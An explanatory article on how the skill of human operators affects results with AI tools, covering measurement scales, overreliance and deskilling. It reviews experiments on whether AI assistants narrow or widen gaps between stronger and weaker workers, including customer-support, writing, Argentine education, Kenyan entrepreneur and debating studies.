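# How the skill of human operators shapes outcomes when using AI tools

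## What operator skill means and how its effect is measured

Operator skill is the competence of the person who directs an AI tool, judges its output and decides what to do with it. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have tried to work out how much of the final result depends on that person and how much on the software. The answer matters for whom employers hire and train, and for how much people can rely on human review to catch the tool's errors.

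Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool Claude Code, rates users' expertise at the task they bring to the tool. In its example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert because they tell the tool exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong at the month-end close. A senior software engineer asking a first question about Rust, a language new to them, counts as a beginner. Sessions rated novice ended in verified success (the job done, with hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

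There are four broad views of what explains differences like this. The first is that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak operators by giving the weak ones much of what the strong ones already had. The second is that AI amplifies the effect of people's judgment, so those with good judgment pull further ahead. The third is that using the tool shapes the judgment needed to direct it, and may weaken that judgment. The fourth is that the operator often makes the result worse than what the tool would have produced alone. These views can all be true at once, for different tasks or over different periods, and each needs its own kind of comparison to test it.

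### Three things called skill

Subject knowledge is what the operator knows about the subject of the task, apart from any skill with AI. An accountant's knowledge of reconciliation rules, for example, would be just as useful if the accountant were instructing a human programmer instead of an AI.

Interaction skill is the ability to instruct an AI tool, filter what it returns and check it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated people's ability to work with AI separately from their ability to solve problems alone, which gives some reason to treat interaction skill as a distinct ability. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use the term "AI literacy" for the capacity to evaluate AI output critically, which is a large part of interaction skill.

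Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their own answers matches their actual accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if about nine turn out right, and badly overconfident if only six do. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes calibration in medicine as the match between a clinician's monitoring of their own reasoning and their diagnostic accuracy.

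Calibration counts as a skill with tools because it affects whether an operator follows the tool when the two disagree. Suppose two operators each get 60% of some type of question right, the tool gets 75% right, and neither operator has special information about the case. An operator who knows both figures should follow the tool. One who believes their own accuracy is 85% will overrule the tool whenever they disagree with it and do worse as a result, despite knowing just as much about the subject as the first operator.

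Researchers rarely measure any of these directly. They use stand-ins such as years of schooling, time in the job, or output before the tool arrived, so a finding about "skilled users" depends on which stand-in they chose. Anthropic had its AI model Claude read each transcript and look at how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. These signs reflect interaction skill as well as subject knowledge, so an expert who types vague one-line requests would presumably get a lower rating than their knowledge deserves.

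### Three kinds of tool

A drafting tool produces text, code or images that the operator can edit, reuse in part or discard. The quality of a draft is a matter of degree, and an operator can still use parts of a poor one.

An advisory tool recommends a decision, and the operator follows the recommendation or doesn't. Greengrass describes the clinical kind, which produces, ranks or explains possible diagnoses and treatments. When the choice is between two diagnoses, no part of the wrong one is usable, and the operator contributes mainly by judging when to follow the tool. Aouad and colleagues make much the same distinction between creation tasks and decision tasks.

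An agent carries out many steps on its own, such as writing and running code, between human instructions. Anthropic reports that a single prompt in Claude Code sessions sets off about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. Operators influence the work mostly by saying what to do beforehand and checking the results afterward.

These are kinds of use more than kinds of product. The same chatbot can draft a letter, advise on a diagnosis and run a data analysis, and someone who edits its letters well may be poor at knowing when to distrust its diagnoses.

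### Levelling, amplification and the choice of scale

Levelling means that a tool improves the performance of weaker operators more than that of stronger ones, so the gap between them shrinks. Amplification means that it improves the performance of stronger operators more, so the gap grows. Both definitions are ambiguous because "more" can be defined in different ways.

Suppose one operator scores 40 without the tool and another scores 80. If the tool adds 30 points to the weaker score and 10 to the stronger, they end up at 70 and 90, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20, which is levelling by any measure. If the tool instead multiplies both scores by 1.5, they end up at 60 and 120. The gap grows to 60 points, but the stronger operator still scores twice as much as the weaker one.

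The difference in points is the absolute gap, and the ratio is the proportional gap. One can grow while the other shrinks, as in the last row below.

| | Weaker operator | Stronger operator | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Tool adds 30 and 10 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Tool multiplies both by 1.5 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Tool adds 20 and 30 | 60 | 110 | 50 | 1.8 |

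In that last row, the stronger operator gained 30 points and the weaker gained 20, so a study could report amplification. But the weaker operator improved by 50% and the stronger by only 37.5%, so a study could also report levelling. Both reports would accurately describe the same four numbers.

Whatever the figures, if two groups start at different levels, a tool that helps them can't raise both by the same amount and also by the same percentage. The claim that it helps everyone equally can therefore hold on at most one of these scales. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that if the treatment and the trait that divides the groups both affect the outcome, the size of the effect will differ between groups on at least one of the two scales.

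Published studies use both absolute and percentage scales, sometimes with little comment. According to *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025), experiments usually test the absolute difference in output between workers who started high and those who started low. Many papers express this difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread, but it is still an absolute gap. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) instead models the logarithm of task time, so its comparisons between groups are percentage changes. On that scale, cutting a ten-hour job to eight hours counts the same as cutting a one-hour job to 48 minutes.

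Whether a tool narrows the gap between operators can depend on whether we compare their accuracy or their ratio of errors. Suppose a tool raises a weak operator from 60% correct to 80%, and a strong one from 90% to 95%. The gap in accuracy halves, from 30 points to 15. But each operator's errors also halve, so the weak operator still makes four times as many as the strong one. For a hospital that counts missed tumours, it isn't obvious that the tool has made the operators more equal.

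Test scores are worse, because nobody knows whether a gain from 40 to 50 is the same size as a gain from 80 to 90. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) names test scores as outcomes whose scale may not be well defined. Many tests also have a maximum score of 100. An operator who starts at 80 on such a test can gain at most 20 points, so a tool that brings everyone near the top will shrink the gap in scores regardless of how it affects the underlying quality of the work. (The score of 120 in the table is possible only on a measure with no maximum, such as tickets closed per week.) Careful researchers check whether scores have bunched at the maximum.

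Benzell and Myers identify another measurement problem. If the weaker operator's score jumps from 40 to 120 while the stronger operator's stays at 80, the gap is 40 points both before and after. Comparing only the size of the gap would show no change, although the two people have swapped ranks. Researchers can detect the swap only if they follow the same individuals, or at least keep the original groups separate.

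The choice of scale also matters for the view that AI multiplies judgment. Literal multiplication widens the absolute gap between operators but leaves the ratio unchanged. Aouad and colleagues allow for this in their mathematical model, where skill *s* and AI assistance *a* can combine in several ways. They can be added, *s* + *a*, so that assistance contributes the same amount at every skill level, or combined as the square root of *s* × *a*, so that assistance adds nothing for someone with no skill. In the square-root version, operators with skills of 4 and 16 get 4 and 8 when assistance is 4, and 6 and 12 when it is 9. The absolute gap grows from 4 to 6, but the ratio stays at 2 to 1. The claim that more skilled operators also gain proportionally more is stronger and needs separate evidence.

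### How an experiment compares strong and weak operators

A randomized experiment measures a tool's effect by comparing people randomly assigned to work with it or without it. The ideal comparison would be the same person doing the same task both ways with nothing else changed, but this is impossible because the second attempt benefits from the first.

Researchers first sort participants into stronger and weaker groups, using something they measured beforehand. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, for instance, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) sorted adults by schooling. Researchers then randomly assign who gets the tool, so motivation, typing speed and everything else should be about evenly distributed between people with the tool and people without it. As Bulbulia (2024) explains in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, this balance allows a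 difference in average results to count as the effect of the treatment.

The experiment then yields four averages. With the numbers from above, weaker operators score 40 without the tool and 70 with it, a gain of 30 points. Stronger operators score 80 without it and 90 with it, a gain of 10. The difference between the two gains is 20 points, which is how much the gap between weaker and stronger operators shrinks.

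Researchers have to sort people by skill before anyone uses the tool. If they ranked people by their scores with the tool, the "strong" group would fill up with those it happened to help. They also need a comparison group that works without the tool. Some people land in the weak group because they had a bad day on the first test, and they will do better on the second with or without the tool. A before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with that improvement. Comparing weak participants who had the tool with weak participants who didn't removes that improvement from the estimate of the tool's effect.

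Sample size is one limit of this design that matters when studies disagree. If the groups are equal in size and their results have a similar spread, the difference between two groups' gains is twice as uncertain as the average gain, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people. A study large enough to show that a tool helps may therefore be too small to show whom it helps most.

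The other limit is that the experiments randomly assigned the tool but not skill. Operators who were already skilled may also be younger or more used to chatbots. Bulbulia separates two easily confused questions: whether the effect of one intervention varies between groups, and what happens when researchers intervene on two things at once. Most experiments on AI and skill answer only the first. To show that skill itself changes what people get from a tool, researchers would have to assign skill at random too, for example by training a randomly chosen half of the participants.

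Usage records are even weaker evidence, at least on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between skilled and unskilled users. Anthropic's figures of 15% and 28 to 33% compare novices with more expert users, but there is no comparison group without the tool. Without AI, the gap between the same people might have been much larger, in which case the tool narrowed it, or smaller, in which case the tool widened it.

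To test whether the operator makes things worse, researchers also need to measure the tool alone, meaning the result an AI system gives with no human contribution beyond the task itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it augmentation when a person with AI beats the person alone, and synergy only when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor scores 60 alone, a diagnostic system scores 80 alone, and the two together score 72. The pair does 12 points better than the doctor but 8 points worse than the system. Researchers who never tested the system alone would miss that 8-point loss.

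### Overreliance, automation bias and deskilling

Overreliance is accepting a tool's output when the operator would have done better to reject or check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The paper distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A rushed operator, for example, can accept an answer without trusting it much.

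The opposite error is underreliance, rejecting output that was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. This standard is more demanding than a good final score, because an operator who accepts all 100 recommendations from a tool that is right 90 times will score 90 without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

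Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own better judgment. Overreliance is the behavior this tendency produces on a given occasion. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, for example, an operator responds to an automated warning that a gauge has entered the danger zone, even though the gauge reads normal. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice that the gauge is in the danger zone when the system gives no warning.

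Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. For example, a radiologist who has read scans with AI help for years may lose the ability to find tumours without it, and a trainee may never learn to find them. Greengrass calls the second case never-skilling. Deskilling is easily confused with an older, related idea, a drop in the skill that a task requires. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) starts with that meaning before turning to the erosion of skill in the person. A task that requires less skill helps a weak operator, which is close to what people mean by levelling. Erosion in the person is harder to see because the tool makes up for the missing skill, so only a test without the tool would show it.

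## The case that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak operators

People who hold this view think an AI tool can supply expertise. A veteran in customer support knows which question will settle a billing problem, and a new recruit doesn't. If the tool suggests the question, the recruit can ask it too, while the veteran gains nothing. On this view, operator skill still matters, but less than before.

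According to Cruces and colleagues, the economist David Autor suggests in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that generative AI could be "skill-democratizing", meaning that people with limited formal training could do work that used to require a long education. For example, a shop manager might produce the kind of sales analysis that once required a trained analyst.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, think AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak operators, which earlier software mostly didn't do. A conventional program needs explicit instructions, so computers took over work that people could write down as rules, such as data entry, and raised the demand for people who could program, analyse data or do research. A machine-learning system instead infers what to do from examples. If the examples come from workers of differing ability, the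 system can learn what the good ones do differently, even if those workers can't explain it, and suggest it to everyone else.

### How weaker workers picked up the habits of stronger ones

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers by studying 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During live chats, it suggested replies that workers could edit or ignore.

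With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. They spent less time on each chat, handled more chats per hour and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers, and an earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices at 34%. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The productivity of the most skilled and most experienced workers barely changed, so the gap shrank in both absolute and proportional terms.

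Several findings fit the idea that the tool spread the best workers' practices. Workers who followed its suggestions more closely gained more, but they chose how closely to follow them, so keenness may explain some of the difference. Less skilled workers also began to word their chats more like skilled workers did. Gains were largest on moderately rare problems. Workers could already handle common problems, and the system had too few examples of very rare ones and sometimes suggested nothing.

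The workers seem to have absorbed some of the expertise. During unexpected software outages, they still resolved issues faster than they had before they started using the assistant, especially those who had used it longest and followed its advice most closely.

This kind of levelling depends on having experts to copy. The top workers increasingly followed the suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best workers contribute fewer original ideas, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from when new problems come up.

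### Levelling when the tool does most of the work

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an early 2023 experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals each did two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, between tasks. On the second task, this group finished 40% faster and got grades 18% higher than the others.

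Without ChatGPT, writers who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between their grades. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. Those who had scored low on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had scored high kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

The levelling here had little to do with people developing better habits. A third of the people in the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output without editing it. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and those who edited for longer didn't get higher grades. People who used ChatGPT also scored no higher than its raw output. If everyone submits nearly the same machine-written text, their grades will be similar regardless of how well each of them writes.

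Studies of other professions using earlier models found similar results. Cui and coauthors ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. According to Cruces and colleagues, access to an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, with larger effects for less experienced developers. Weaker performers also gained more in an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

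### A test across levels of education

All of these experiments compared people who were fairly alike. Workers who do the same job at the same company have usually passed the same hiring process, and Noy and Zhang's participants had all been to college. Autor's argument is about people with much less training than the experts, so testing it requires comparing a wider range of people.

Cruces and colleagues compared more and less educated adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. They recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 online. The less educated group, 520 people, had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had completed more than half of one, and most had finished it.

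Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. The attached report contained text, a figure and a table. Participants had to write a reply that answered three questions about the cause of the problem and proposed a solution, and good replies could earn them about $18 in gift cards. About half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report loaded.

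An AI model graded the replies, giving two thirds of the weight to content and one third to writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and the correlation between their grades and the model's was above 0.9.

Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.834 in the more educated group. (The unit is the standard deviation of scores among less educated people without the assistant.) The gap between the groups fell by about three quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139. The remaining gap isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the gap may have closed completely. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than more educated people without it.

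These figures probably understate the effect of using the assistant, because about 16% of the people who had it never used it, and the researchers suspect that 13% of the comparison group used some other AI tool against the rules.

The maximum score doesn't seem to have produced the levelling, since only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated people with the assistant scored at or very near it. It may still have held back the more educated group a little, because a larger share of them scored that high.

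How much the gap narrowed depends on how it is measured, though. Without the assistant, 49.5% of the less educated group and 64.7% of the more educated group found the root cause of the problem. With it, 84.1% and 88.1% did, so the gap fell from 15 percentage points to 4. But the less educated group missed the cause 1.4 times as often as the more educated group without the assistant and still 1.3 times as often with it, so the gap in relative failure rates narrowed much less.

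Cruces and colleagues say the gap narrowed because the assistant is good at structuring problems and writing up answers, which less educated participants had more trouble doing. Participants still had to judge the assistant's output and fit it into a reply, and the researchers think education continued to matter for those tasks.

### Why some of the gap remained

In the chat logs, the more educated participants used the assistant about as much as the less educated ones. Both groups sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. About two thirds of the users in each group simply asked it to write the reply.

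The more educated users gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem. They were also more likely to open with a highly specific request and to work through the conversation in an organized way, by about 7 percentage points in each case. Less educated users were 10 points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their reply in full, while more educated users more often paraphrased it or mixed it with their own writing.

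These differences are modest, and the researchers treat them as associations. More of the educated group had used AI before the experiment (77%, compared with 68%), so practice with chatbots may explain part of the apparent effect of schooling.

Right after the task, all participants answered questions about it without the assistant. They explained the root cause as if the boss hadn't read their email yet, then answered two multiple-choice questions. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated participants, they scored 0.071 higher, which could be chance. If participants had only been passing along the assistant's answers, those who had used it might have scored lower than the comparison group.

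Much more of the gap between the groups remained when people worked without the assistant. The gap was 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had it and 0.200 among those who had, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of the levelling lasted only while people had the assistant. This is consistent with the claim that AI supplies expertise, but it gives little reason to think that people keep that expertise once they stop using it.

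How much participants learned seems to have depended on how they worked. Cruces and colleagues split the participants who had asked the assistant for a lot of help by whether they had spent more or less time on the task than the typical person. The two groups wrote equally good replies, but on the later questions the slower group scored 0.732 and the faster group 0.065.

People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious. The later questions were about the same business problem and came only minutes afterward, so they test whether people had understood and remembered the answer. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the result learning.

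### Losses among the strongest workers

A gap can also narrow because the strongest people get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to a random 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

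On average, the assistant cut the time workers needed to identify the problem by 8.2% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 on a five-point scale. It had no measurable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new authority to solve problems, because company rules still limited what they could offer. It seems to have improved customers' experience of the service more than the results they got.

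The researchers then divided the workers into fifths by the ratings customers had given them in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows how often workers in each fifth used the suggestions, and the estimated effect of having access to them.

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Chats in which workers used a suggestion | Effect on customer rating (1 to 5) | Effect on length of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
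| Weakest | 39.3% | +0.81 | −5.9% |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | no clear effect |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | −2.3% |
| Fourth | 18.0% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Strongest | 18.3% | −0.28 | no clear effect |

The weakest workers used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest and gained by far the most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 points.

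The rating figures for each fifth are probably too large at both ends. Workers who landed in the bottom fifth after a run of angry customers would have recovered somewhat without any tool, and the regression doesn't seem to correct for this recovery. It adjusts for each worker, each day and factors such as the number of chats the worker juggled the day before, but none of its listed terms allows the ratings in each fifth to drift on their own. In the weakest fifth, the average rating of workers with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect of the tool.

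The estimates for the top fifth also look too large when scaled up. Ni and colleagues calculate that a top worker who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would lose 1.5 points out of 5. A drop that large is hard to believe for a tool that only drafts the opening of a conversation.

The results for chat length are more trustworthy because the researchers didn't use it to sort workers. The weakest fifth gained most on that measure too. A small loss of quality among the strongest workers is also plausible, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one at a different company with a different tool.

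Top workers at Alibaba used the assistant less than most and were more sceptical of it in a later survey, so they don't seem to have over-trusted it. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted their routine. Workers there handle several chats at once, and the top ones seem to have spent more time in other chats when they used the assistant. They also replied more slowly later in a conversation, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is statistically weak, though, and the researchers present the disruption as a conjecture.

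If the explanation is right, the harm came from how the tool fitted into the work, and a different design might avoid it. These workers were also the best of a group of recent recruits, so the trial can't show how the tool would affect someone with ten years in the job.

### Tasks that somebody has already defined

The strongest objection to this view is that the people in these studies didn't have to work out what the task was. Cruces and colleagues gave everyone the same report and the same three questions, and loaded the report into the assistant for them. Noy and Zhang told each professional what to write. In the two customer-support studies the problems varied, but customers brought them to the workers, and Alibaba had standard procedures for handling them. The developer trials took place in real jobs, but they measured how many tasks developers completed, not whether those were the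 right tasks to take on.

Much of what experts know is useful before this point. An experienced manager may notice that the cafeteria has a problem before anyone writes a report about it, or realize that the boss is asking the wrong questions. Participants in the experiments had no chance to do either, so the results don't show whether AI narrows that part of the gap.

Noy and Zhang raise much of this objection. Their tasks fitted into short, self-contained prompts and required no knowledge of a particular company, while real work often has vaguer goals and requires people to decide what to do. Participants rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment, but two weeks later those who were using it in their jobs rated it 3.66. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their work, mostly because it didn't know enough about their customers or products.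 Noy and Zhang expected ChatGPT's usefulness to depend more on the user's skills in open-ended work than it had in their experiment.

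## The case that AI multiplies the judgment operators already have

In open-ended work, an operator has to decide what to ask before the tool can help. A shop owner who asks for better adverts will get advice about adverts, even if the real problem is that the shop runs out of stock every Friday. On this second view, people who already know what to ask gain the most from an AI tool, because it does what the operator tells it.

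Tony Frost and Christian Dippel of the Ivey Business School in Canada call AI "a skill amplifier, not a skill creator". According to The Independent Singapore's *‘AI is a skill amplifier’* (2026), they think experienced professionals know which questions to ask, can tell when an output has gone off track and can assemble the pieces into something that makes sense. An (2025), in *AI as Cognitive Amplifier*, reaches much the same conclusion after years of training people to use AI tools and seeing them get very different results from the same tool.

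Impressions like these can't establish amplification, because skilled people would probably have done better work without AI too.

### Why cheap prediction could make judgment more valuable

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give a general reason to expect AI to amplify its operators' judgment. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They define prediction as using information you have to fill in what you don't, such as next month's sales or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and judgment as working out how much each possible outcome matters.

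A decision under uncertainty needs both prediction and judgment. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 5% chance of a tumour still has to weigh the harm of missing it against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. When predictions become easier to get, people use more of them, including in decisions they used to make by habit. Those decisions also need judgment, so demand for it rises, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink.

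Suppose two people organize outdoor concerts. Hiring a tent costs $2,000. If it rains and there is no tent, the organizer has to refund $10,000. The first organizer knows this, but the second hasn't read the contract and thinks the refunds would come to $3,000. It rains on 30% of concert days.

Without a forecast, the first organizer expects to lose 30% of $10,000, or $3,000, by going without a tent, so she hires one every time for $2,000. The second expects to lose only $900, so he never hires one and actually loses an average of $3,000 per concert.

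Now both get a forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain on half the days and no chance on the other half. The first organizer hires a tent only on the risky days, and her average cost per concert falls from $2,000 to $1,000. For the second, the expected cost of going without a tent on those days is 60% of $3,000, or $1,800. That is still less than the $2,000 a tent costs, so he never hires one and gains nothing from the forecast.

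| Forecast | Average cost, organizer who knows the stakes | Average cost, organizer who doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 60% on half the days, 0% on the rest | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Perfect | $600 | $600 | $0 |

The last row fits the argument poorly. If the forecast is always right, the second organizer also hires a tent whenever rain is coming, because even he knows that losing $3,000 is worse than paying $2,000. Both organizers then pay for a tent on 30% of days, and the gap between them disappears. In this example, knowing the stakes is worth most when the forecast is useful but still uncertain. With a perfect forecast, judgment would matter only if people who knew what was coming could still disagree about what to do.

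The argument also doesn't establish which operators have the judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that automating one task can raise the value of skills that many workers have, which could reduce inequality. Satellite navigation, for example, took away much of the advantage of taxi drivers who had memorized a city's streets and made the job easier for anyone who could drive. AI prediction widens the gap between operators only if the judgment it makes more valuable is scarce and belongs mostly to people who were already ahead.

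### An experiment with business owners in Kenya

The most direct test of the amplification view took place in Kenya in 2023. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues used Facebook adverts to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

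The researchers gave a random half of the owners an AI assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, with added instructions about Kenyan businesses. If an owner asked how to raise money, for instance, it would suggest family or an informal savings group instead of venture capital. Owners could ask about anything, and it answered each question with three to five pieces of advice.

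The other half got a placebo, a business guide from the International Labour Organization. People rarely read such guides, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing changes to their business. Because both groups knew that someone had tried to help them, owners with the assistant had little extra reason to report good results out of politeness.

Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and four over the following two months. The researchers combined the figures into one index. They had announced in advance that they would compare owners whose earlier performance was above the median with those below it.

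| Owners | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | no clear effect |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The average hides opposite results, because the stronger half of the owners seems to have gained while the weaker half lost. The gap between them therefore widened in both absolute and proportional terms. The two effects differed by 0.27 standard deviations, and this difference remained statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several ways of dividing the owners. Neither gender nor earlier use of ChatGPT made a detectable difference.

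The loss for the weaker half is better established than the gain for the stronger half. The interval for the gain includes zero because a few very successful businesses make the figures noisy. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version accepted by *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that high performers "may have benefited" by over 15%. The pattern was also weakest when the researchers converted revenue and profit to a scale similar to a logarithm, which they consider unsuitable here because it clusters businesses reporting almost nothing far from the rest.

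### Why the weaker owners lost

If the assistant had multiplied everyone's results by the same number, weaker owners would also have gained, but by less. Something else must explain their loss, and the researchers have changed their minds about what it is.

In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. They measured how closely the wording of each question resembled a description of a business in deep trouble, compared with one that was doing fine. One owner wrote that low demand had bankrupted the shop, while another had 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location. Good advice can help the second owner much more than the first.

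The evidence for this was weak. Questions from stronger owners scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on difficulty, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence was slightly stronger when the researchers counted each message separately, but they couldn't tell whether weaker owners chose hard problems or had more of them.

In a later revision, Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation. Both groups had asked about similar topics, from crop pests to digital payments, and sent similar numbers of messages. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49.2% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A model trained on the assistant's answers did no better.

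The owners did differ in what they did next. On average, each received almost 24 suggestions, far more than anyone could carry out. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. If a shop cuts prices and doesn't sell more, its revenue falls, and adverts that bring in no customers add to its costs.

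Stronger owners more often acted on suggestions that fitted their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Stronger owners with the assistant also used 20% more rare words, such as "biodegradable" and "headphones", to describe their changes than stronger owners without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes were more specific.

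This explanation accounts for the losses. Suppose some suggestions would raise profits by 15% and others would cut them by 15%. Getting two dozen suggestions instead of a few helps an owner who can tell the good ones from the bad, but it may hurt one who can't, because each extra suggestion is another chance to make an expensive mistake.

The researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, though, and parts of it are uncertain. The estimate for discounts and adverts is imprecise, with an interval from about 1 to 23 points. Rare words are an indirect measure of good decisions. The experiment did not test whether the price cuts caused the losses. An experienced business adviser might also spot a difference between the two sets of questions that the model did not detect.

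Earlier performance is also only a stand-in for judgment. A stronger business may have had more cash to try something new, or a better location that would have made almost any change work. The owner of a struggling stall might know that gaming accessories would bring in customers but be unable to afford them.

The judgment in this experiment also differs slightly from what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb mean by the word. All the owners presumably knew they wanted more profit. The hard part was predicting whether a discount would bring enough customers into a particular shop. The assistant couldn't predict this well because its only information about the shop was what the owner had typed. David Holtz, one of the researchers, draws a broader lesson in a Columbia Business School article: "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." He also thinks a few changes to the experiment, such as adding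 human coaches, could make the assistant useful to most owners.

### University students in a debating contest

The Kenyan owners chose their own questions, so the two groups may have used the assistant for different things. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes an experiment that gave participants much less choice. In spring 2023, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities held a series of one-on-one debates on topics such as rent control and the retirement age. The organizers assigned each student's topic, side and opponent.

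Nobody could use AI in the first round, which gave a measure of each student's ability. A random half of the students then had 20 minutes of ChatGPT training and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. The others could use the internet but no AI tools. Three experts who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate on five criteria.

Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had scored in the top half in the first round, ChatGPT raised scores by 5.2%, or 0.47 standard deviations. Those in the bottom half gained nothing. Roldán-Monés also found an improvement of 12% among students with merit scholarships and a statistically insignificant 1.7% among those without.

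ChatGPT helped weaker students present their position more clearly, but it didn't improve their scores on the other four criteria, which included the credibility of their evidence and their ability to refute an opponent. Stronger students improved on four of the five criteria. Roldán-Monés thinks weaker students got less useful material out of ChatGPT and were worse at telling good content from bad.

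He also argues that debating differs from the writing tasks in earlier experiments because students can't paste in an answer. They have three minutes to make their case and two to respond to their opponent. Even a debater who starts with ChatGPT's text has to understand it well enough to defend it aloud.

The students didn't choose their topics, so the weaker students can't have done worse because they picked harder topics. But dividing only 142 students by ability and access to ChatGPT leaves about 35 in each group, so a few unusual debaters could change the results. The students with ChatGPT also got a training session that the others didn't, and the stronger students may have learned more from it. In that case, some of the amplification would come from the training.

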